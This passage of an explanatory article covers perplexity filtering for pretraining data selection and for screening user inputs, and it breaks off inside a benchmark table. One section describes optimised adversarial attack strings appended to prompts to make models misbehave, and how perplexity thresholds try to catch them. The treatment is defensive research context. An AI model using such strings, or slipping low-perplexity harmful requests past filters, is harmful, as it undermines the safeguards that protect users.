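# Perplexity as a filter for training data and for user inputs

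## What is perplexity, and how does it become a filter?

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a particular language model. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) credits the measure to Jelinek and colleagues, who introduced it in 1977 in work on speech recognition. Researchers usually use it to compare language models. They compute each model's perplexity on a text that is in none of the models' training data, and prefer the model with the lowest value. A perplexity filter instead uses a single model to score different texts, and a developer keeps or rejects each text according to its score. Before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers use the scores to choose which web text a new model will learn from. After release, they use them to stop suspicious messages or documents before the model acts on them.

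### The formula and a worked example

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a token as the model's smallest unit of data, which can be a byte, a character, a piece of a word or something longer. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which a good model puts much of its probability on words such as "blue" or "clear" and hardly any on "refrigerator".

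To score a finished text, one runs the model along it and notes, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here x is the text, N is the number of tokens in it, and tᵢ is the token at position i. The term p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of that token given all the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms from the first token to the last. The minus sign makes the result positive, since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Every added token makes the whole text less probable, so dividing by N keeps long texts from scoring worse just because they are long. If the logarithms are base 2, the average is in bits and perplexity is 2 raised to that average, which gives the same value.

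A model might give the four tokens in "first this then that" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. If the writer instead spells the third word "den", a spelling rare in the model's training data, the model might give that token a probability of 1/1024.

| | first | this | then / den | that | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, with "then" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 | about 3.4 |
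| Bits, with "den" | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3.5 | about 11.3 |

Respelling one word has more than tripled the score. In a real model, the respelling would also change the probability of the next word, "that", but the example leaves this out. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a perplexity of k as the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options, so the respelling takes the model from a choice among three or four tokens to a choice among eleven. Perplexity has a minimum of 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty, and no maximum.

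### A score for a text and a reference model

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin scored the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with three simple models trained on that newspaper. The perplexity was 962 with the model that used no preceding words, 170 with the model that used one, and 109 with the model that used two. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the model that does the scoring the reference model, to distinguish it from the model they later train on the text that passes the filter. A filter on user inputs also has a reference model, usually a different one from the model the filter protects.

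A text's perplexity depends heavily on the reference model's training corpus. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, state that, as a general rule, the more a text resembles the training data, the lower its perplexity tends to be. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language of three colour words and a model trained mostly on "red", which gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" and "blue" 0.1 each. The text "red red red red blue" then has a perplexity of 1.89. A text made up only of "green" and "blue" would score 10, though it is equally valid in that language. Real corpora are unbalanced too. Jurafsky and Martin point to tweets with features of African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many, but not all, African Americans. Such tweets may contain "finna", which marks the immediate future, or "den" for "then", and a model needs training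 data in AAL to predict these words.

The tokenizer also affects the score. Tokenizer builders fill the vocabulary with sequences that are frequent in some corpus, so, as Serrano and colleagues note, words from a language or variety with little text in that corpus break into more pieces. Having more pieces does not necessarily raise perplexity. If the tokenizer splits "den" into two tokens with probabilities 1/256 and 1/4, the word still has a probability of 1/1024 and the text still takes 14 bits, but those bits are spread over five tokens instead of four, so perplexity falls from 11.3 to about 7. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes token-level perplexity as biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. In an experiment in *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), a new tokenizer cut perplexity on test text by 12 per cent, from 323.71 to 283.85, but bits per character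 fell by only 0.9 per cent, so most of the apparent gain came from averaging over different tokens.

Many researchers therefore report bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the raw text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure also favors some tokenizers over others. They tested untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, such models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so the tokenizer alone gave some of them an advantage. The paper also proves that no metric can do all three of the following: give its best score only to the true distribution, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. A filtering cut-off that suits one reference model therefore has no meaning for another, and a developer who changes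 the model has to set it again.

A text's length and context affect its perplexity even when the model and tokenizer stay fixed. Later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict, so perplexity generally falls as a text gets longer. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-2 large to score 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores stabilized only above about 100 tokens. Two sentences about Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that length also matters with the newer OLMo2-13B, where an unexpected word raises perplexity most in short sentences.

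Perplexity also depends on how much context each token has, which the person running the computation chooses. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, scores one long Wikipedia text with GPT-2 large, which can process 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gives a perplexity of 19.44, because the first tokens of each block have almost no context. Overlapping the blocks by half gives 16.44. A developer who applies a published cut-off therefore needs to know which procedure was used to set it.

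### N-gram and neural reference models

The reference models that need the least compute are n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it, using counts from a corpus. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the counting with queries to a restaurant guide. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in the queries and "want" follows it 827 times, so a model with one word of context gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", such a model predicts the next word from "beautifully" alone.

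Longer contexts help, but longer sequences soon become too rare to count reliably. In Shakespeare's works, only six different tokens follow "It cannot be". A corpus may contain "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". A bare count would then give the phrase a probability of zero, which makes perplexity infinite. N-gram models avoid this with smoothing, which moves a little probability from frequent sequences to unseen ones. How a filter treats a good new phrase therefore depends partly on how much probability smoothing gives it.

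Scoring text with an n-gram model is fast because it consists of looking up stored counts or probabilities, which toolkits such as KenLM pack into compact tables. A neural reference model is slower because it has to pass every token through millions or billions of learned parameters, usually on graphics processors. But it can use hundreds or thousands of preceding tokens, and it can give a sensible probability to a sequence that never occurred in its training data because similar sequences did.

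An n-gram model's perplexity can be a poor substitute for a neural model's. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning the text of scanned books, compared scores from KenLM n-gram models with the perplexity of Qwen3, a family of neural models, on 3,067 random pages. The n-gram scores agreed closely with one another and identified pages with extremely high neural perplexity. But after the developers removed the top and bottom 1 per cent on each n-gram measure, 111 pages in all, the scores had almost no correlation with neural perplexity. A small neural model was a much better substitute for a large one, and the project adopted the smallest. The rankings by the versions with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters had a Kendall's tau of 0.782, which means that, leaving ties aside, they put about 89 of every 100 pairs of pages in the same order.

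Scanned pages have their own kinds of noise, so the result may not hold for web text. If it does, n-gram and neural filters will score garbage similarly but nearly everything else differently, including the ordinary documents that make up most of a corpus.

### From a score to a decision

Albalak and colleagues describe every data selection method as a utility function, which gives each text a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. In a perplexity filter, the number is the text's perplexity and the decision depends on a cut-off. The formula for perplexity doesn't determine where the cut-off should lie or which side of it to keep. For example, a filter that keeps scores below 10 keeps "first this then that" and removes "first this den that", while a filter that keeps scores between 5 and 20 does the reverse.

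Before pretraining, developers have the whole collection, so they can set the cut-off as a percentile, which fixes how much text they keep whatever the raw values are. Marion and colleagues split a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into pieces of equal length to remove the effect of length. They scored every piece and kept only the low, middle or high part of the distribution. To keep the middle 30 per cent, for example, they kept the pieces between the 35th and 65th percentiles. Some developers build a preference for one kind of prose into the reference model itself, for instance by training it on Wikipedia. *Institutional Books* provides a dataset with a bits-per-byte score for each paragraph, and users set their own minimum and maximum.

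At deployment, inputs arrive one at a time, so the operator has to set a perplexity threshold in advance, for example one that few harmless sample messages exceed. The usual target is an optimised attack string, a sequence of tokens found by automated search, often unreadable, that an attacker adds to a prompt to make a model misbehave. Such strings tend to have very high perplexity. But perplexity is least stable on short texts, and user messages are often short. They also differ in length, so a single threshold treats them unequally. Some filters use windowed perplexity, computed over short stretches of the text, so that averaging over the whole message doesn't hide one odd stretch.

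Mistakes also affect people differently in the two settings. When a data filter wrongly drops a web page, it removes one page among billions and the writer will almost certainly never know, whereas a user whose message is wrongly stopped is waiting for an answer. A screen's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

### Improbable text and bad text

Both uses depend on improbable text being, often enough, text the developer does not want. This is a reasonable assumption for random characters and badly garbled scans. But the formula does not measure grammar, truth, harm or usefulness, and perplexity can be a poor guide to each of them.

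Low perplexity is most closely related to grammaticality, but the two differ. Ungrammatical word orders are usually improbable, but so are correct sentences with unusual words. Among the short continuations that *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* examines, a grammatical one in which "carrot" modifies "sound" has the highest perplexity, while a string of repetitions and a very simple sentence have the lowest. In 2022, Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia text twelve times, and average perplexity fell from 411.99 to 4.84. A few extreme texts inflate the first average, but the effect does not depend on them, since no text scored higher than its original even with just three repetitions. In a separate run, deleting only the final punctuation mark, which hardly affects readability, raised the average from 169.3 to 279.5.

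A filter that selects only for low perplexity will also favour repetitive pages, which are highly predictable but teach a model little. Marion and colleagues found that the lowest-perplexity part of their web data was not the best part to train on.

A false statement can have as low a perplexity as a true one, because a familiar error in familiar words is easy to predict. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared perplexity with FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy, on model-generated texts about scientific topics and found that low perplexity did not predict accuracy. Models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example, often produced text with lower perplexity and more factual errors than a model fine-tuned without it.

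Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a single error in a long text may barely change it. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. They prove, for a broad class of Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), that if a model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with high confidence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The wrong bit adds a limited amount to the total negative log-probability, and dividing by N, the number of tokens, makes its effect smaller as the text gets longer. In the worked example, the respelled word raised the perplexity of a four-token text from 3.4 to 11.3. In a text of a thousand tokens with the same average otherwise, it would raise perplexity from 3.36 to 3.38.

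Perplexity is least related to harm. A request for help poisoning someone can have low perplexity because it uses common words in their most common order. A harmless question can score far higher if it uses a spelling that was rare in the reference model's training data. A filter that rejects everything above a threshold between those two scores would block the harmless question and let the poisoning request through.

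## How is perplexity used to choose pretraining data?

Developers choose pretraining data by perplexity in two ways, which differ in the text they use to train the reference model. In a closeness filter, they train it on a corpus they already consider good, often Wikipedia, and keep the web text with low perplexity, because that text resembles the corpus. In difficulty pruning, they train it on a random slice of the web text itself, score the rest, and keep the low, middle or high band of perplexity. Here, unlike in a closeness filter, low perplexity is often a reason to discard a text, because a model gains little from training on what it can already predict.

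### Moore and Lewis's cross-entropy difference

Filters that select text similar to a target corpus are older than large language models. Speech recognition and machine translation systems once relied on n-gram models to choose between possible outputs. Their developers usually had a little text of the kind the system had to produce and much more text of other kinds. *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Moore and Lewis, 2010) credits two earlier groups, from 1997 and 2002, with training a model on the small in-domain corpus, scoring every segment of the larger pool with it, and keeping the segments below a perplexity threshold.

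This score has a weakness. A sentence can be probable under the in-domain model merely because it consists of common words. Moore and Lewis added a second model, trained on a random sample of the pool, and subtracted its score:

score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s)

Here H_I(s) is the cross-entropy of segment s under the in-domain model, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. H_N(s) is the same quantity under the pool model. The method keeps every segment whose score is below a cut-off. Suppose that the target is parliamentary debate, that the pool is news, and that the two models give these values in bits per word:

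| Sentence | Parliament model | News model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He said he would go home." | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| "The rapporteur tabled two amendments." | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Selecting by in-domain perplexity alone favours the first sentence, which scores 64 against the second's 256. Selecting by the difference favours the second, because it is far more probable in a parliament than in a newspaper. *Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, 2015) describes the method as preferring sentences that are like the target task and unlike the pool average.

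Moore and Lewis justify the score with Bayes' rule. They imagine that the pool N contains a hidden part N_I with the same distribution as the in-domain corpus I. The probability that a segment from the pool belongs to that part is

P(N_I | s, N) = P(s | I) · P(N_I | N) / P(s | N)

P(N_I | N), the in-domain share of the pool, is unknown, but it is the same for every segment and so does not affect the ranking. The ranking then depends only on the ratio of the segment's probabilities under the two models. Taking the logarithm of this ratio, dividing by length and reversing the sign gives the cross-entropy difference, H_I(s) − H_N(s). In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, against 0.04 for the cross-entropy difference. Selecting on the undivided ratio therefore favours very short sentences, and Moore and Lewis found it not significantly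 better than random selection.

For their main test they used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the in-domain corpus. The pool was Gigaword, a collection of English newswire with 3.4 billion tokens. They trained 4-gram models on subsets of different sizes and measured each model's perplexity on 2,000 later sentences from the Parliament. They also tried a method that Klakow had proposed in 2000, which scores a segment by how much its removal from the pool changes the fit of a word-frequency model to the in-domain text. The best result for each method was:

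| Selection method | Share of Gigaword used | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 135 |
| In-domain perplexity alone | 36% | 124 |
| Klakow's method | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | under 7% | 101 |

A model trained on less than a fourteenth of the pool predicted parliamentary English better than one trained on the whole pool. However, Moore and Lewis also used perplexity to judge the models, and they called the study preliminary because they had not yet shown that the method led to better translations. Five years later, Axelrod reported better translations using a version of the score for bilingual text. Training on the most relevant 1 to 20 per cent of the data produced translation systems that were smaller, cheaper, faster and often better.

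The method only works if the target and the pool differ. If both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the scores can't rank them, according to the abstract of a later paper by Axelrod. The abstract is reproduced in *Christian leads discussion of Cynical selection of LM training data*, a notice from Clippers, a university discussion group.

### The CCNet pipeline

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) filters Common Crawl pages in dozens of languages by their closeness to Wikipedia. As the 1997 and 2002 groups did, it scores text with a model of the target alone. It doesn't subtract the score from a model of the pool, so it tends to favor pages written in common words, whatever their subject.

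The pipeline handles one monthly snapshot of the web at a time. The February 2019 snapshot held about 3 billion pages and 24 terabytes of text. The first step is deduplication, since repeated paragraphs made up 70 per cent of the text. The software puts each paragraph into lower case, replaces its numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short code from the result. Paragraphs with the same code count as copies. The codes for a whole snapshot would take up too much memory, so the software looks for copies within blocks of about 3 per cent of the snapshot. Deduplication removes copied articles, navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact details.

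The pipeline then identifies each page's language. A classifier called fastText gives the page a score between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages. The pipeline assigns the page to the language with the highest score if that score is above 0.5, and otherwise discards it. Deduplication comes before this step because it removes the English menus and notices that appear on many pages in other languages and can mislead the classifier. Wenzek and colleagues found that this order recovered more documents, especially in languages with little text on the web.

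The third step is to score the text by perplexity. For each of 48 languages, Wenzek and colleagues trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four, on Wikipedia. The 5-gram models used Kneser-Ney smoothing and ran on the KenLM toolkit. In the main processing pass, the language model took 13 per cent of the processor time and the tokenizer 33 per cent. The output covers 174 languages, so most of them have no perplexity score, though they hold little of the text.

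Finally, the pipeline divides the pages in each scored language into three equal parts by perplexity: a head, a middle and a tail. The two cut-offs differ between languages because their perplexity distributions differ. Wenzek and colleagues attribute this mostly to the size of each language's Wikipedia rather than to the quality of its web text. Their English model had about 45 times as much training text as their Gujarati one. A common cut-off would therefore have penalised languages for having a small Wikipedia. Separate cut-offs avoid this, but they make the labels relative, because the head contains a third of a language's pages whether most of its web text is excellent or poor.

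To check whether the ranking followed quality, Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings on each third of the English and Polish data. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The test consisted of analogies of the kind "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?". The total scores were:

| | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
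| English | 77.9 | 74.2 | 62.0 |
| Polish | 65.3 | 62.8 | 59.9 |

The order is the same in both languages, but in English most of the drop in score comes between the middle and the tail, while in Polish the two drops are nearly equal. This is good evidence that the thirds differ in a way that matters for training. It is weaker evidence for deleting the tail, because the test did not include embeddings trained on all three parts together, and because analogies about capitals and word forms suit text that resembles an encyclopedia. On a separate task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT models trained on the head beat BERT models trained on Wikipedia by 3.3 points on average, but that comparison also left out the middle and the tail.

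Wenzek and colleagues kept the tail because they had found valid text in it whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, and they thought that some of it "could be useful for specific applications". CCNet was therefore originally a way of labelling text, and its users decided what to keep.

### Corpora that used closeness filters

Some later developers did delete the tail. Albalak and colleagues noted in 2024 that a few organisations hold much of the knowledge about data selection and that many of them do not share their methods, so it is hard to tell how common deletion is among leading companies. The open corpora are better documented.

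*RedPajama* (2024) describes two datasets built with CCNet. RedPajama-V1 attempted to recreate the training data of LLaMA, the language model that Meta released in 2023. LLaMA's developers had run five snapshots of Common Crawl through CCNet. The RedPajama developers did the same with five snapshots they chose themselves, kept the head and middle, and discarded the tail. They also ran a quality classifier that compared pages with sites cited on Wikipedia. For RedPajama-V2, which covers 84 snapshots in five languages, they returned to CCNet's original idea of keeping all three parts as labels. They added many other measurements so that users could choose which pages to keep.

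A fixed perplexity cut-off can select a much larger share of a new dataset than expected. In RedPajama-V2, the tail holds 71 per cent of the documents (80.5 billion of 113.3 billion) and 59 per cent of the tokens, so discarding it would remove far more than the worst third of the web. A likely reason is that the cut-offs were set on CCNet's own data, which has a different distribution from the RedPajama-V2 snapshots.

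Perplexity was used more sparingly for ROOTS, the training corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62 per cent of the text came from sources that volunteers had picked and documented. The perplexity filter was applied only to the other 38 per cent, which came from a processed web crawl called OSCAR. The reference models were again KenLM 5-gram models, trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles. Native speakers of 13 languages set the cut-offs by hand, using a tool that showed which documents each setting would remove. They chose lenient cut-offs to keep the corpus diverse and avoid biasing it too far towards Wikipedia. Perplexity was one of several filters, which together removed between 5.2 per cent of the documents (in Basque) and 48.8 per cent (in Bengali).

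Setting cut-offs by hand is difficult for the 167 languages in the CulturaX dataset. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites the cost of finding experienced native speakers and the small samples that the ROOTS volunteers used, a few thousand documents per language. Some of the ROOTS cut-offs were almost outside the range of the full data, so those filters had almost no effect. CulturaX uses percentiles instead. Its developers trained KenLM models on Wikipedia and removed every document above the 90th percentile of perplexity for its language. They compared several percentiles between the 75th and the 95th and found that the 90th gave the best data in the languages they examined.

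A percentile cutoff is easy to apply to every language, but this filter removes a tenth of the documents in each one, whether its web text is clean or half spam. Nguyen and colleagues also treat a marked difference from Wikipedia as a sign of noise, whereas Wenzek and colleagues had found that some of the text furthest from Wikipedia was valid.

### Difficulty pruning

In difficulty pruning there is no chosen corpus. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, set out the procedure as an algorithm:

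1. Split the pool at random into two parts.
2. Train a small reference model on one part. Theirs had 125 million parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens.
3. Compute the reference model's perplexity on every text in the other part.
4. Choose a band (low, medium or high) and the share of texts to keep.
5. Train the final model on the texts in that band.

Because the split is random, the reference model has not trained on the documents it scores, so its scores do not simply reflect memorization. The reference model can be much smaller than the final model, which had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters in these experiments. It also does not need to be fully trained. Marion and colleagues, who had tested the same kind of pruning a year earlier, found that a reference model trained on 14 per cent of its data barely separated useful text from the rest, while one trained on 55 per cent worked about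 as well as a fully trained one.

Because the reference model comes from the same pool as the text it scores, a low perplexity means that a text is easy to predict for a model trained on similar text, not that the text is closer than the pool to some better corpus. Marion and colleagues call such examples "easy". A model learns little from them because training raises the probability p of the token that comes next at each position, and the correction to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The correction is 90 times smaller when p is 0.99 than when it is 0.1. A page of standard legal notices may therefore take as much computing time as an essay but change the model far less.

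A large correction is not always useful, though. Random characters also have high perplexity, and a model that trains on them learns nothing it can use elsewhere. The medium band is a compromise that avoids both noise and text the model can already predict. The amount of garbage in the high band depends on earlier cleaning. Marion and colleagues and Ankner and colleagues both started from data that other filters had already cleaned, so their high bands held less garbage than CCNet's tail would. This helps explain how Ankner and colleagues got their best results from the high band on the Pile corpus and from the medium band on Dolma.

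Difficulty pruning and the closeness filters turn out to use different parts of Moore and Lewis's formula:

| Procedure | Score | Training text of the reference model | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Lewis | H_I − H_N | Target corpus for one model, sample of the pool for the other | Lowest scores |
| CCNet and its successors | H_I | Target corpus | Usually the lowest scores |
| Difficulty pruning | H_N | Sample of the pool | Low, middle or high band |

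Moore and Lewis subtract H_N, so among segments equally close to the target, they already favour those that are harder to predict from the pool. A closeness filter is a case of what Albalak and colleagues call distribution matching, which selects data with the properties of a desired target. Difficulty pruning has no such target. Ankner and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that an n-gram filter estimates whether new text belongs with a curated corpus, while their own score is closer to an estimate of how difficult an example is.

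Developers have mixed the two approaches. Marion and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on Wikipedia and kept the middle band of its scores. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reuses the KenLM model from ROOTS and compares three selections from a web corpus: the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the half with the lowest perplexity, and the band between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The last selection discards the quarter most like Wikipedia, which makes sense only if very predictable text has a defect of its own.

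### Open pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Perplexity filters are still used, often as one late cleaning step among many. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) first removes poor text with a quality classifier trained on 2,520 hand-labelled documents. It then uses a KenLM filter to remove text above a perplexity threshold, to catch badly encoded pages and extraction errors that the earlier steps missed. CCNet used perplexity more broadly, to rank all the text in a language.

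Several of these projects set cut-offs by inspection. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity training data, scores text with a 5-gram model of English Wikipedia, and its developers chose a separate threshold for each source after looking at samples. Separate thresholds can allow for good technical text that differs greatly from Wikipedia. *BhashaKritika* (2025) applies KenLM models to synthetic text in Indian languages. For each language, its developers scored a set of clean, high-quality samples and put the cut-off at the 80th percentile, which rejects a fifth of them. In some languages, the developers found good text among the rejects and raised the cut-off.

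*LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, uses a neural reference model instead. Its developers scored the text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, with the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 and dropped every document with a perplexity above 30. They report that these documents were often noisy or poorly matched to their aims. The score measures distance from whatever text Qwen3's developers used, rather than from a corpus that LegalOne's developers had chosen or a sample of their pool. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) name two drawbacks of perplexity filtering: running a model over the text takes time, and the model's scores are unreliable on noisy or unfamiliar text. They propose filtering by token frequencies instead.

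Other pipelines remove text with very low perplexity as well as text with very high perplexity. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) uses CCNet's models to find scanned documents with many recognition errors. At first, the developers set only an upper limit for each collection, by hand. In version 1.1 of the dataset, they split the documents into chunks and kept those that a classifier recognised as French and that had a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. A perplexity below 10 is very low for ordinary prose under a 5-gram model, so the lower limit presumably removes formulaic fragments.

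*SynthCoder* (2025) gives explicit reasons for removing examples with very low or very high perplexity, though from post-training data for code completion. It discarded the 5 per cent with the lowest perplexity because the model had probably mastered them already, and the 5 per cent with the highest because they were more likely to contain errors. It measured perplexity with the same model that was about to be trained, so it built a separate dataset for each model family. This suits filtering by difficulty better than a shared reference model does, since an example that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

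Perplexity can also shape a corpus indirectly, by helping to evaluate other filters. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, used it to judge the minimum number of words a document must have. Its developers suspected that a common minimum of 50 words let through too much poor text. Raising it to 171 gave the lowest mean and median perplexity of the four settings they compared, which they took as a sign of better data. But perplexity generally falls as texts get longer, so a higher minimum could have lowered the average even if the short documents were just as well written.

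## Do models trained on the selected text turn out better?

Models trained on the selected text often turn out better, but the gains are modest and depend on the corpus, the perplexity band and the measure of success. In most of the experiments, researchers train two models of the same size for the same number of tokens, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compare them. The largest model trained on perplexity-filtered text in any of the experiments has 4.2 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

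### Test perplexity as a measure of success

Marion and colleagues judged models trained on pruned data mainly by test perplexity, their perplexity on held-out text. The unpruned training set held 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl. They trained models with 124 million parameters for 33 billion tokens, so training passed over even the unpruned set about 4.4 times. The test set was another 266 million tokens from the same crawl.

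The best setting kept the middle half of the text by perplexity, as scored by a reference model with 52 billion parameters. It lowered test perplexity by 0.97 per cent compared with no pruning, while keeping only the middle 30 per cent lowered it by 0.80 per cent. Training on the lowest-perplexity text worked poorly, and the results got worse as the reference model grew, apparently because better reference models were better at finding text from which a model learns little.

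Marion and colleagues repeated the test with models of 1.5 billion parameters, and perplexity pruning improved on no pruning by up to 1.5 per cent. A model trained on randomly pruned text also beat one trained on all the text, so perplexity explains only part of the gain. Perplexity pruning did better than random pruning at every share of data they tried, but by less than 1.5 per cent.

Test perplexity is a doubtful measure here, because a filter changes the training text but not the test text. Suppose a test set is half legal notices and half essays. A model trained on everything averages 1 bit per token on the notices and 3 bits on the essays, which gives an overall average of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. A second model, trained without legal notices, averages 1.4 bits on the notices and 2.9 on the essays, which gives an overall average of 2.15 bits and a perplexity of about 4.4. The second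 model has the worse test perplexity even though it predicts the essays better and the developer removed the notices on purpose.

Ankner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, found this pattern in real models. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on two corpora and measured both test perplexity and performance on 33 question-answering tasks:

| Training text | Test perplexity (lower is better) | Benchmark average (higher is better) |
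|---|---|---|
| Pile, unpruned | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| Pile, high band | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, unpruned | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, middle band | 14.33 | 15.35 |

On both corpora, pruning made the model worse at predicting the original text but better at the tasks. The benchmark average is low because it is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. On a test with four options, 40 per cent correct becomes a score of 20.

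*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives the same reason for comparing filters by task performance instead of loss. Its perplexity-filtered model had the lowest training loss of all the strategies compared, because the filter had removed the hard examples. But its loss on unfiltered validation text was higher than that of the model trained without a filter. Neither loss measures how useful the model is. Moore and Lewis avoided this problem in 2010 by testing on parliamentary text, the text they wanted to model.

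Marion and colleagues measured perplexity on an unfiltered test set, which favours the unpruned model, so their 0.97 per cent improvement may understate the benefit of the middle band. The measure may also have made useful settings look bad. Their 52-billion-parameter reference model led to test perplexity 2.2 per cent lower than the best result with a 124-million-parameter one, which implies that the smaller model's best selection gave perplexity about 1 per cent higher than no pruning. Ankner and colleagues used a reference model almost the same size as the smaller one and saw clear gains on benchmarks. The corpora and the sizes of the trained models also differed, so the measure may not fully explain the different results.

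Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their models on six classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They pruned only the pretraining text. The model pretrained on the middle half beat the unpruned model on four tasks and lost on two, and their average scores differed by less than 0.1 points.

EL2N, a rival score, measures the average error in a model's next-token probabilities early in training. When each score was used to keep half the data, selecting by perplexity gave a test perplexity 1.33 per cent better than selecting by EL2N. On GLUE, however, the best EL2N setting beat the best perplexity setting on all six tasks. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but they don't support the claim that perplexity is the better score.

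GLUE scores show how pretraining data affects a model's performance after fine-tuning. Choosing the fine-tuning examples by perplexity is a separate problem, because the model can already predict ordinary text and the dataset is far smaller. A perplexity range that works for pretraining may therefore be wrong for fine-tuning.

### Benchmark gains by band, corpus and model size

Ankner and colleagues tried all three bands on each corpus with 1-billion-parameter models, keeping half the text each time. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models with the best band only:

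| Text kept | Pile, 1B | Dolma, 1B | Pile, 3B | Dolma, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 | 18.63 | 19.20 |
| Low band | 9.56 | 12.96 | – | – |
| Middle band | 13.50 | 15.35 | – | 19.79 |
| High band | 15.62 | 14.52 | 20.67 | – |

The low band was the worst choice on both corpora, which agrees with Marion and colleagues and doesn't depend on test perplexity. The middle band was best on Dolma, but on the Pile it did worse than the high band and slightly worse than no pruning.

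The results at 3 billion parameters are stronger evidence than those at 1 billion. At 1 billion, Ankner and colleagues chose the best perplexity band using the same tasks on which they reported the gain, which tends to overstate the gain. At 3 billion, they had already fixed the band, and pruning still helped on both corpora, although they used the same tasks and had only two runs per setting.

The larger models also reached the score of the model trained on unpruned data in about 31 per cent fewer training steps on the Pile and 12 per cent fewer on Dolma. Training the reference model and scoring the text use up some of this saving, but not much. Training the 125-million-parameter reference model took about 2 per cent as much compute as training the 3-billion-parameter model, by the usual rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Scoring twice as much text as the larger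 model needs would add roughly another 3 per cent.

On Dolma, the gain from training on the selected text shrank from 1.51 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.59 at 3 billion. When Ankner and colleagues trained the smaller model on five times as many tokens, its gain fell to 0.84. On the Pile, the gain stayed between 1.74 and 2.04 in all three settings. Ankner and colleagues had expected longer training to increase the gain from cleaner data, but it didn't on either corpus.

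*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found the opposite trend with model size. Its closeness filter used an n-gram model of Wikipedia. C4 is a web corpus that earlier rules had cleaned, and OSCAR is a noisier one. The scores are averages over 19 language tasks:

| Corpus and model size | Unfiltered | Lowest-perplexity quarter |
|---|---|---|
| C4, 2.8B | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 21.0 |
| C4, 4.2B | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 25.3 |
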